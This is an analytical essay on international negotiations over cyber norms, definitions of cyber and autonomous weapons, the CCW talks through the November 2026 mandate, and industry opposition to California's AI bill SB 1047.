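In 1998 Russia asked the United Nations to define an "information weapon" and consider banning it. In July 2025, after six expert groups and two larger working groups, governments were still inviting each other to share their views on what technical terms meant. They had agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and they had accepted that international law applies there. But they could not settle how that law applies, whether they need a new treaty, or whether rules should cover what people say online as well as what they do to computers.

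### Russia's proposal of 1998

Lavrov and Ivanov (1998), in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, asked the UN to take up the threat of "information wars". Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister, wrote the letter, and Lavrov, its ambassador to the UN, passed it on. Ivanov admitted that the threat was perhaps "only potential" but wanted preventive measures at once, because an information weapon might be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. The attached draft resolution asked governments how to define "information weapon" and "information war", and whether to prohibit the development, production or use of the most dangerous information weapons.

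Six weeks later Russia had removed the forecast. In its revised draft, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), it asked governments only to define "basic notions" and consider "international principles", and did not mention information weapons, mass destruction or a ban. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to a UN fact sheet also called *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*. Presumably the vaguer wording helped, because governments could support discussing the danger without accepting Russia's account of it.

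### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russia and China use the term "information security", which covers the content of messages as well as the machines that carry them. Western governments prefer "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks and data from intrusion and damage.

Suppose exiled journalists in a neighbouring country publish evidence on their website that their president has stolen public money, and crowds in the capital demand that the president resign. The journalists have not broken into a computer or slowed a network, so a cybersecurity treaty would not affect them. An information security treaty could treat the website as a threat to the state's political stability and oblige the neighbour to close it. Both treaties would forbid a foreign intelligence service from shutting down the country's power grid.

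Some governments have come close to asking for the broader rule. In a 2013 reply to the United Nations, Cuba said that using telecommunications with the intent of "undermining the legal and political order of States" violated international norms. In 2011, Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct that would have committed governments to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. According to CRI Hindi (2026), the Hindi service of Chinese state radio, China has since extended its idea of "cyber sovereignty" to "digital sovereignty" in a paper it gave to the UN in July 2026.

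Western governments also worry about content now. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), all states expressed concern about covert information campaigns that other states run to influence their politics. But that wording covers secret operations by governments, so it doesn't apply to the journalists in the example, who work openly and for themselves. Many governments that fear foreign propaganda would still reject a treaty that regulates what a website may publish.

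### From no report in 2005 to agreed norms in 2015

The first UN expert group on the subject, with fifteen member countries, began work in 2004 and ended in 2005 without an agreed report. The members disagreed about whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure, and about how to describe the military use of information technology. A second group agreed on a report in 2010.

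In 2013 the third group made the most important legal advance by agreeing that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. Its members included Russia, China and the United States, which, like the other two permanent members of the Security Council, have belonged to every group. Each side gained something from the text, which affirmed state sovereignty over activities involving these technologies and required governments to respect human rights when securing their networks.

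In 2015 the fourth group added the eleven voluntary norms. One is that a state should not breach its legal obligations by intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power or water supply. The group also reached agreement on law by leaving out the most contested terms. It noted a state's right "to take measures consistent with international law" without using the word "self-defence", and listed the law-of-war principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming that law. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, judged that the substance of the groups' work had peaked in 2013 and that their difficulties were clear by the end of 2015.

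### The three legal questions of 2017

The fifth group had instructions to study how international law applies, so it could not easily avoid the contested terms. It failed in June 2017 over paragraph 34 of its draft report, which dealt with self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law, according to *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a paper from the European Society of International Law.

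*Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017) gives the American account. Markoff, then the State Department's deputy coordinator for cyber issues, had wanted "clear and direct statements" on all three subjects. Only Cuba published an explanation from the other side. *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), a highly critical legal analysis in Just Security, quotes Cuba's explanation and adds that Russia and China reportedly objected too.

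States disputed whether the report should confirm that Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. Cuba argued that the draft tried to "establish equivalence" between malicious use of computers and armed attack. Just Security replied that very few cyber operations would be serious enough to qualify, but conceded that lawyers had not settled the threshold. That uncertainty makes Cuba's worry partly reasonable, because the state that claims to be the victim is the first to judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

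Countermeasures are otherwise illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. For example, if one government's hackers disrupted another's ports, the victim might break into the hackers' servers and disable them. Cuba objected that this would permit "unilateral action" and wanted states to settle such disputes through multilateral procedures. Opponents also pointed out that it is hard to know who carried out an attack. Just Security considers this a problem of fact that leaves the legal right intact, because a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable. That rule protects the wrongly targeted country only if it can show its innocence, which may take technical skill that poorer states lack.

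Humanitarian law limits how states may fight once a war has begun, for example by protecting hospitals. Cuba said that applying it to cyber operations "would legitimize a scenario of war". Just Security said this confused the rules on how to fight with the separate rules on whether a state may fight at all. A ban on bombing hospitals does not make it legal to start a war. That legal argument is hard to fault, but Cuba's point was partly political. Governments might read a UN text on the conduct of cyber war as a sign that cyber war had become normal.

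Markoff concluded that the states refusing to affirm these rules believed they could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints". Just Security suggested that they may also have wanted to stop the West from appearing to write the rules, or to deny it a legal basis for responding to their own operations. The United States had an interest of its own, because a recognised right to respond is worth most to a country that can trace an attack and strike back.

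The next group got around the dispute over humanitarian law. Its 2021 report named the law explicitly, noted that it applies only in armed conflict, and called for further study of how and when its principles apply to cyber operations. The group also responded to Cuba's objection almost word for word, adding that recalling these principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Cuba was not a member of that group and raised the objection again in 2025.

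### Two ways to call a rule premature

In 2017 opponents of the American text said it was too early in the development of cyberspace to discuss how the law applied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Western governments use the same argument against new rules. Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, reports that in July 2025 France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand asked to delete paragraphs on developing further norms, calling them premature without consensus. Israel said that governments must first agree on how existing law applies, and that there is currently no need for a new binding treaty.

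In its statement in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Russia repeated its call for a universal convention on information security and described the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law as unacceptable. It cited the new UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof that existing law is insufficient. This argument is weak because governments may well need a treaty to help their police exchange evidence, but that does not show a gap in the law on when a state may use force.

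Either position can be sincere, since the choice between writing new rules and first clarifying the old ones depends on how well the old ones fit computers. But both also suit powerful states. A convention needs Western agreement, so Russia can contest existing law for years while it waits for the replacement. Western governments avoid new limits, and they can interpret many details of the old law for themselves as long as those details remain unsettled.

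Russia's argument that regulation is premature is harder to take at face value given its own record. In 1998 it called for immediate action to prevent a weapon that perhaps did not yet exist. In November 2017, in the talks on autonomous weapons, it objected to regulation on the grounds that there were no working samples. The two statements were made nineteen years apart, and different officials may have held different views. Still, Russia's position seems to have depended more on whether it wanted the rule than on whether the weapon existed.

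The Pacific Islands Forum has a better argument for waiting. In July 2026 it warned against moving "too quickly" towards binding obligations, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It said that many countries first need lawyers who can work out what existing law requires of them. The Forum includes Australia and New Zealand, which already have such lawyers and share the Western position, but most of its members are very small states. It also said the discussion would be timely once states had received training and every state had had a chance to form a view. Other governments can supply the training.

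Not all governments fit into the two camps, either. Egypt joined 32 other states, most of them European, in asking for more work on existing law, including humanitarian law. A year earlier, it had said that interest in existing law did not rule out a binding treaty.

### Why "cyber weapon" is hard to define

The Montreal Protocol could list CFCs by name because a molecule of CFC-11 is the same substance in any factory. Computer code is harder to list because the same code can be used for a security test or an attack. Suppose that when a web server receives a request longer than the memory set aside for it, the extra data overwrite the neighbouring memory and the server runs any instructions they contain. A security tester sends such a request, with the owner's permission, to find out whether the server is vulnerable. A spy sends the same request without permission and copies the files.

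A treaty could define a cyber weapon by its capability, by its purpose or by its effect.

- A definition by capability would cover any program that can take control of someone else's computer. It would catch the tester's tools, and a ban on possession would also catch the samples of malicious code that antivirus companies need to study.
- A definition by purpose would leave the tester alone, but an inspector would have to know what the programmer or user intended. Inspectors of biological laboratories face the same problem.
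- A definition by effect would often identify the weapon only after someone had used it. The effect also depends on the target. A command to restart a computer is a nuisance on a laptop and may be dangerous on a machine that controls a chemical plant.

Some code is easier to classify. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was built to damage the centrifuges of an Iranian uranium plant and is clearly not a general testing tool. A treaty could perhaps ban such sabotage programs, but the ban would not cover the ordinary intrusion tools that spies and criminals use far more often. If the treaty listed banned programs, an attacker could also change one slightly so that it no longer matched the list.

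In their 2025 report, states worried about the growing market for intrusion tools but emphasised that governments could use such tools lawfully and that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". Cuba objected that there was no common understanding on the "supposed neutrality" of information technology.

The voluntary norms regulate conduct, so governments don't have to agree on how to define the tools of an attack. A norm against damaging a power grid applies whether the attacker uses a purpose-built program or a stolen password. The dispute over definitions continues, but it shifts to what counts as critical infrastructure, because each government decides which of its own infrastructure qualifies.

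### The 2025 report and the permanent mechanism

After 2017 the talks split in two. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, while the United States sponsored another small expert group. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021. A second open working group then ran until July 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus. Bean called this a significant breakthrough in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, but thought meaningful language on norms had been watered down.

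The working group's most practical achievement was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. Russia proposed the directory, which opened in May 2024. Governments could agree on it without defining a cyber weapon or settling how international law applies.

The final text left out much of the work on law. El Salvador regretted the loss of a sentence explaining that a cyber operation could count as a use of force if its scale and effects matched those of a conventional one. Australia was disappointed by the removal of a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution, because governments had adopted that resolution by consensus. States also dropped a planned group on international law, a decision Egypt called "very alarming". According to Digital Watch, many delegations complained that the text omitted explicit language on humanitarian law but kept minority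 proposals for new conventions. The United States was more satisfied, since the text still recorded that states had discussed humanitarian law.

They also argued over whether to call for the use of information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* reports that the United States, Canada and Australia objected that armed forces already use it in war and that humanitarian law should regulate that use. Cuba wanted exclusively peaceful use because it feared that rules for cyber war would amount to consent to it.

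A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group. Its full name combines the subject of Russia's 1998 resolution (information and communications technologies, or ICTs, and international security) with that of a rival French proposal ("responsible State behaviour"). The new body also decides by consensus.

The Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 began with a procedural objection from Russia about the election of the chair, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the agenda, and the session ended without an agreed agenda. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, resolved the matter in informal consultations, and states adopted the agenda without objection when the first full session opened on 20 July.

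They spent that week on threats, norms, law and training. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Russia again emphasised legally binding agreements. The European Union replied, in effect, that existing law was "fit for purpose" and that more than 100 states had published a position on it, alone or through a regional organisation. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also describes complaints that governments had blocked outside experts from attending. Two smaller groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on training, were due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

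### How much the forecasts mattered

Part of Russia's 1998 forecast came true. In 2025 every state accepted that a number of governments were developing information technologies for military use, that these were becoming more likely to be used in conflicts between states, and that such use had already occurred in several regions. Despite this agreement, Russia still wanted a convention and Western governments still opposed one, which suggests that doubts about the threat had not been what was holding up a treaty.

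At the July 2026 session, delegations from several regions warned that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and helps less skilled attackers, and these new forecasts also seem to have caused little argument. Russia had complained in 2025, but about how the subject was organised. It said that dividing information security into separate topics such as AI and quantum computing would widen the technological gap between countries.

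Control of information explains the dispute over terms and part of the 2005 failure. It explains the 2017 failure less well, because that conflict was over who may use force or retaliate, and on whose judgement. The issues in 2017 were self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law, which have little to do with what people may publish.

Technical disagreement mattered most in the argument about tracing attacks. If investigators could quickly prove an attacker's identity to everyone, countermeasures would be less likely to hit an innocent country, and a state like Cuba would have less reason to fear them. But better tracing would not answer Cuba's objection to humanitarian law, and any government that wanted to hide its own attacks would find countermeasures less welcome.

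## Autonomous weapons talks since 2013

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on rules. In between, opponents of a treaty disputed whether the weapons existed, what the term meant and whether existing law was inadequate. Whether the weapons existed depended on the definition, because some definitions covered weapons that armies had owned for decades and others covered only weapons that nobody had built.

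### The expert group and its mandates

Participants in the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 could only exchange views. The Group of Governmental Experts that followed is open to every CCW member. Governments cancelled its first session, planned for August 2017, because several members had not paid their dues, so it first met that November. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were not binding and mostly restated law that states already accepted.

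In December 2021, many states wanted a negotiating mandate but did not get one. In March 2022, Russia objected to the group's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally instead.

In 2023 members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so supporters of a treaty could regard the work as a first draft, while Russia could welcome it as more discussion. The group's Dutch chair kept a "rolling text", a draft that changed after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said this text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed.

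The group's task was first to examine the technology, then to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself, but in thirteen years its members have never agreed to "negotiate" one.

### The claim that no such weapon existed

Russia's 2017 complaint about the lack of "working samples" was true only under some definitions of autonomous weapons, and Russia came close to admitting this a few months later. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), Russia noted that some governments counted automated systems as autonomous weapons and believed they were already in wide use, while others thought real autonomous weapons were only a future possibility. Russia then argued that existing systems "should not be classified" as lethal autonomous weapons, and that for the time being the group could discuss only what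 future weapons with "advanced" AI might be like.

This seems inconsistent with Russia's complaint, in the same paper, about "speculative discussions", because a group that may discuss only weapons nobody has built can hardly avoid speculating.

British officials also said in the informal meetings that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. They reserved the term for a machine that could understand a commander's broader intent and decide for itself how to achieve it. The forecast was reasonable for such a machine in the mid-2010s, though it looks weaker now that AI models can turn a broad instruction into a plan. Because the definition left out simpler weapons that already existed, the forecast gave Britain no reason to regulate them. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the British definition as out of step with those of most other governments.

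A 2012 Pentagon directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also set out how officials should approve new ones. In 2017, American delegates argued that it was premature to negotiate a treaty and warned against restrictions that might block weapons able to spare civilians. They did not need to deny that autonomous weapons existed to make either argument.

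Russia did not repeat its complaint about samples in its 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. It called it "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can be more effective than human operators and less likely to make mistakes, but still described talks on rules for them as "premature".

Russia's reason had changed to mainly arguing that existing law was enough. That position is consistent, but "premature" is an odd word for it, because if existing law is enough, new rules will be as unnecessary in twenty years as they are today.

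### One munition under four definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In the 1990s, Israel began exporting one called the Harpy, which searches for radar signals and attacks their source. Suppose an army gives a similar weapon an area to search for air-defence radars, launches it, and has no further contact with it. The table applies four definitions to this weapon.

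| Definition | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Covers the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2018 and 2024 | Uncrewed equipment, other than a munition, that can work without an operator | No |
| Britain, 2017 | A machine that understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | No |
| China, 2018 | A lethal device that works without human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond human expectations | No |
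| International Committee of the Red Cross | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |

Russia's definition excludes the Harpy because it is a munition. In 2018 Russia also opposed discussing drones in these talks, so classifying the Harpy as an exploding drone would not have brought it into them. Russia wanted to leave out existing highly automated systems as well, which would have excluded the Harpy on a third ground.

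The munition fails the British test because it compares radar signals with a stored pattern and has no information about the purpose of the attack. If the enemy surrendered an hour after launch, the munition would still dive at the first radar it detected.

China's working paper of April 2018 listed five characteristics of fully autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human control, cannot be stopped once launched, attack indiscriminately and learn. Munitions that attack only radars can be lethal and work without human control, but they do not attack indiscriminately or learn, and some models can abort an attack. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, few armies would want it, since its own side could not stop it. Its use would also already be illegal, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. That month China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous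 weapons, which under its own definition would restrict it very little.

The Red Cross definition covers the munition because it depends only on what the machine does. The definition also covers the automatic guns that warships have long used to shoot down incoming missiles. Russia was therefore right to object in 2018 that defining autonomous weapons by target identification and the command to strike would cover systems already in service.

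Russia then took such a definition as evidence of a wish to take these functions away from machines altogether. This doesn't follow, because a treaty can define a broad class of weapons and ban only part of it. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons designed to attack people. It proposed restricting the rest, for example by limiting how long and over what area they may operate. Under these rules, a military could keep the ship's gun and probably the radar-hunting munition.

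Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Russia opposes it too, and said in both papers that governments should not divide the weapons into "bad" and "good" ones. But without some division of this kind, governments that adopt a broad definition must either ban everything it covers or ban nothing. A narrow definition avoids that choice because it leaves little to regulate.

### "Lethal" and "identifying"

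In 2025 delegates argued over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the group's definition. Those who wanted to remove it pointed out that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and their homes from destruction, so a weapon's legality does not depend on whether it kills. Those who wanted to keep it replied that the group's mandate was about lethal systems. If the word stayed, the owner of a drone that hunts for electrical substations could say that it was built to destroy equipment and so fell outside the definition, even if a hospital then lost its power.

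The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report's definition covers one or more weapons and the technical components "operating together" with them. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without its human operator intervening. Governments can still dispute how much the loss-of-life wording excludes. A broad reading would exclude very little, because almost any explosive weapon can kill someone. A government that read the wording as referring to a weapon's intended use could exclude the substation drone.

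The 2026 argument over target identification also affects what the definition covers. Identifying a target means recognising what it is, such as a tank rather than a tractor. Selecting it means choosing that tank from several, and engaging it means attacking it. The report joins the three with "and", so a government could argue that a weapon must do all three to count. If an analyst marks a column of vehicles as enemy tanks and a drone then decides which one to hit, the drone's owner could say that the definition does not cover it because a person identified the target.

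In other ways the definition is very broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari compares it with earlier drafts in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Those drafts required the weapon and its components to be functionally integrated. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently.

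Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The arrangement can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Because the definition depends on what a combination of machines can do, it could cover sensors that merely might feed information into an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari does not think a broad definition is necessarily a mistake, but expects these open questions to return in any negotiation.

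Russia accepted a definition based on functions when it joined the consensus in September, having resisted one in 2018 and 2024. It could no longer complain that there was no agreed definition, although the agreed wording still left much open to dispute.

### Why opponents think existing law is enough

The United States and Russia mainly argue that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Under that law, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. An army that fires an indiscriminate weapon breaks the law whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be legal.

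Russia argues that states already regulate Article 36 weapons reviews well at national level and need no common procedure. It notes that Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review or require anyone to publish the result. This weakens Russia's argument, because other governments cannot tell how carefully a review was done, or whether it was done at all.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, described the existing rules as "the bare minimum" in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Hinds stressed that a commander remains responsible for an attack, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Russia agrees that responsibility stays with the official who orders the weapon's use. Hinds and Russia disagree about whether the law should define more fully what that official has to control.

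If a commander sends the radar-hunting munition to search 400 square kilometres for six hours, they have to judge at launch whether civilians will be near any radar it may find, including one that the enemy moves into a village in the fifth hour. The general rules require precautions but set no limit on search time. A treaty could set a limit, or at least require the commander to set one. Governments have supplemented the general rules in this way before, in the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons.

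Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. In its papers, Russia compares them with guided bombs, which hit the intended building more often than unguided ones, and notes that an operator's physical or mental state does not affect machines. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits. The argument is serious because a frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, while a machine can wait, since nobody dies if it is destroyed.

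But guiding a weapon accurately is different from choosing the right target. A precise munition will still hit a school bus if it mistakes the bus for an army truck. Civilian deaths also depend on the number of attacks, so a forecast of better accuracy is not enough to predict fewer deaths. In a hypothetical case, soldiers carry out 100 strikes and hit civilians by mistake in 10 of them. If a machine halves that error rate but is cheap enough for the army to carry out 400 strikes, 20 will hit civilians by mistake. An army might not increase its attacks at all.

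Another objection is that a definition written too early may be wrong. In 2018 Russia warned against "hasty decisions" and said that a definition should allow for both the current understanding of the weapons and future developments. Sari's example of a changing network supports the warning, because a definition written around a single drone would not have covered the network. But Russia also asked for a definition that described the types of weapon covered and that scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists would all understand in the same way. It is hard to write a definition that is specific about types of weapon, open to future ones and acceptable to all five professions. Negotiators could reduce the risk of an early mistake by scheduling regular revisions, as governments did for ozone.

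Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as political and doubts that anyone can set criteria for it. Yet its 2024 paper lists ways to keep weapons under control, including limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, geographical scope and scale, as well as timely deactivation. The Red Cross had proposed nearly the same limits in 2021. The two therefore largely agree on good practice but differ over whether it should be compulsory, because Russia wants the form of control to "remain at the discretion of States".

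### The changes to the September 2026 report

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat as saying that the American position hardened in the months before the expert group's last session. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this. American diplomats formally approached at least six countries about the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

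Most countries at the session supported the draft, but the United States and Russia asked for late changes. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, they forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, gives more details from the same investigation. The changes took about fifteen hours in a closed meeting without cameras or campaign groups. The two governments also had the words "predictably" and "reliably" and a passage on ethical considerations removed. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

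It is unclear which government asked for which deletion. Russia had recommended greater reliability and continuous monitoring by operators in 2024, so it may have objected to including them in an international text and not to the ideas themselves. The Post's account relies on documents and on three people with knowledge of the talks, one of whom called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts".

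Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The organisation campaigns for a treaty and had reason to judge the report favourably, because if it had not been adopted, the November conference would have had no agreed text to work from.

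### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years to decide on future work. Løvold reported that before this one, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru drafted a mandate with a slower timetable than the seven countries wanted, as they were asking for a treaty in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Pope and the Red Cross all pressed for binding rules. In August, the Red Cross published a working paper setting out what a treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

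Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR. The table compares the main proposals with the mandate governments adopted.

| Proposal | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | 25 days in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol |
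| Schialer | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | Two years | An instrument whose legal status is undecided |

Early in the week, a clear majority supported a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important words in square brackets. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate, which would have left the group's task unchanged. Others wanted the new text mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

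Løvold describes a series of concessions by the majority on Friday night. The majority replaced the "protocol" with an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that is true, no argument about the technology could have changed its answer that night. Governments accepted the text shortly before five in the morning, after the majority had also given up the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions.

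Accounts of the result differ. The Swiss government welcomed "a significant step forward", but Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting, says the talks on a negotiating mandate collapsed. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones governments can regulate. This appears to describe the two-tier approach.

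The opponents made some concessions. The United States had asked for five years and got two, and it did not secure a promise that the result would be voluntary. Russia accepted a task that goes beyond discussion. But the group must elaborate the instrument by consensus, so either government can still block a binding text in 2028 or leave a voluntary one as the only option.

### How many states wanted binding rules

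Published counts of the states that support negotiations differ because they measure different things. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join them. The Red Cross counted more than 70 states that supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument.

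Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The news site The Science Diplomat made a weaker claim, that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries were in favour, and the Guardian put the number at more than 100.

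In October, 163 governments voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on controlling AI weapons. This is the largest figure but the least informative about support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a resolution without agreeing to negotiate binding limits on its own weapons.

If all 98 states were CCW members, they made up 77% of the 128 members. That would be enough for a two-thirds majority (86 states) but not for seven-eighths (112), unless some of the undecided states joined them. Counting states also treats them as equal, although a treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would leave many of those weapons unregulated.

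### What armies were using by 2026

The early forecasts can now be compared with weapons in use. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The investigators said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish whether any had chosen a target on its own. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently were deployed in a few conflict zones, though ABC News added that their use was not yet widespread.

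Most drones still have a human operator. NPR reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that people still control them, if only very remotely. The United Nations attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. That figure covers drones in general, so it is poor evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

AI also helps people find targets. American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to the Post's investigation. Such a system would probably fall outside the September definition because a person may still approve each strike, but at a thousand targets a day that approval may be brief. The deleted requirement for human review would have addressed this risk. The Pentagon's policy called for human judgement over autonomous weapons, but in June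 2026 President Trump ordered officials to update it within 90 days, and they had published no new version by late September. The United States was therefore asking other governments to rely on national controls while it was rewriting its own.

Russia was wrong to suggest in 2017 that there was nothing to examine, since radar-hunting munitions were already on sale. Campaigners who feared that fully autonomous weapons would soon be everywhere were also wrong about the pace, at least up to 2026. Britain's forecast has not yet failed, because no army is known to have a weapon that understands its commander's intent. That definition is so strict that the forecast could stay correct for years even if simpler machines were killing people.

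### Would agreed forecasts have changed anyone's position?

Agreement about the technology would probably not have changed Russia's position. In 2017 Russia said the obstacle was the lack of samples, and in 2018 it added the lack of a definition. By 2024 it was describing the weapons as better than human operators, and in September 2026 it accepted a definition. Two months later it still refused to "negotiate". Its belief that existing law is enough could explain this record without dishonesty, but that would mean its arguments about samples and definitions had never been decisive.

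The United States is a slightly different case because it had accepted since 2012 that autonomous weapons were possible, so a timeline dispute was never central to its position. If states agreed that the weapons would kill more civilians than human soldiers do, this would damage the US argument about precision. American lawyers could still oppose a treaty by replying that existing law would forbid any weapon that harmful. If the forecast were for fewer civilian deaths, they would say that a treaty might keep a better weapon off the battlefield.

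Some supporters of a treaty are just as unlikely to change their minds. Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is a "moral red line" and not a fault that engineers can fix. Proof that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers would not settle the matter for someone with that view. The Red Cross also has practical worries about unpredictable weapons. Better evidence could reduce those worries, but the organization would still want a ban on weapons that target people.

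Forecasts may have mattered more to governments without a fixed position. The number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Drones were changing several wars during that time, but the chair's draft was also improving and campaigners were lobbying hard, so it is difficult to say how much the fighting contributed. These governments were not blocking the mandate, and under the consensus rule their support could not overcome a Russian objection.

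A forecast about who will own the weapons might have more effect on the large military powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Russia already lists keeping such weapons away from non-state groups among its recommended safeguards. If Russia and the United States both expected their enemies to have cheap autonomous drones, they would have their own reason to want limits. But they might respond with export controls and keep their own weapons as they are.

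## Companies, lawmakers and the demand for more evidence about AI

In the summer of 2024, companies, trade groups and members of Congress sent letters to California's leaders opposing a bill on the most capable AI models. The letters are public and give detailed reasons, so they are better evidence than diplomats' guarded statements of how opponents of AI rules use forecasts.

National and European rules also affect what governments will accept in a treaty. A government seldom agrees to an international duty it has refused to impose on its own companies. A company that expects strict rules at home may want a treaty that binds its foreign competitors, as DuPont did with CFCs.

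### What the opponents of SB 1047 disputed

The California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". According to Roll Call (2024), the bill's opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress.

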